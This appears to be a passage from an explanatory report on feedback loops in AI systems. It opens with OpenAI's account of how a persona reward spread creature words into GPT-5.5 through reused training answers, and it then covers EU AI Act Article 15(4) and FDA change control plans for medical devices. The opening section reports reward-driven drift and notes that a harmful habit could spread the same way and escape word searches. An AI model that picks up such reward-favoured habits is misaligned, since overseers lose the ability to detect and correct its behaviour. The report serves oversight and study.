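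The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers with creature words over other answers to the same problem. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the habit, the model produced more of them, and some of its answers became examples for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with "goblin" or "gremlin".

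OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI did not measure how much of the growth came from reusing answers and how much from the reward alone. The habit was mostly harmless, but a harmful one could spread the same way and be harder to find with a word search.

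### European law

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must design these systems so that biased outputs affect later inputs as little as possible, if at all, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects these loops to robustness, the article's broader subject, because a model's outputs can change the data it later receives so that that data no longer resembles its training data.

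The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it without changing the wording of Article 15 (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit the requirements for some of these products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

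Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended text doesn't specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change, so it is unclear whether a system that retrains every week would stay exempt.

Article 15(4) also doesn't define when a system "continues to learn", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a model that staff retrain each quarter or an agent that only adds to its memory. It sets no measure of bias, sample size or threshold for stopping, and it doesn't require a set of cases kept outside the loop. Developers may use backup plans but don't have to. The appliedAI Institute's practical guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, illustrates the duty with a hiring assistant and mentions anomaly detection as one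 way to monitor performance, but this would do little against a loop that changes the data gradually.

The amendments also allow organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but do not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after release. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes such monitoring as key to dealing with systems that continue to learn. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

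### Change control for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both automatic updates and those that staff carry out. The 2025 edition keeps the same three parts of the plan.

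The guidance is not binding, but the law lets a manufacturer skip a new submission only for changes consistent with the authorised plan. The 2024 edition recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance, which serve as a stopping rule for updates. If an update fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not install the update. In one hypothetical example in the guidance, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, and the retrained monitor's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

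FDA recommends testing each new version of a device against both the last version and the original, because small losses can add up over repeated updates. If each update were allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity relative to the last version, ten updates could lose ten points. FDA also asks whether errors in the reference diagnoses are independent of the device's errors. They may not be if the doctors who made those diagnoses had seen the device's output.

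Manufacturers propose the margins, sample sizes and monitoring frequency, and the FDA reviews them for each device. One question that an appendix lists for manufacturers to consider is whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling devices back to a previous version. The question does not cover the records that the withdrawn version produced or the treatment that patients received because of it.
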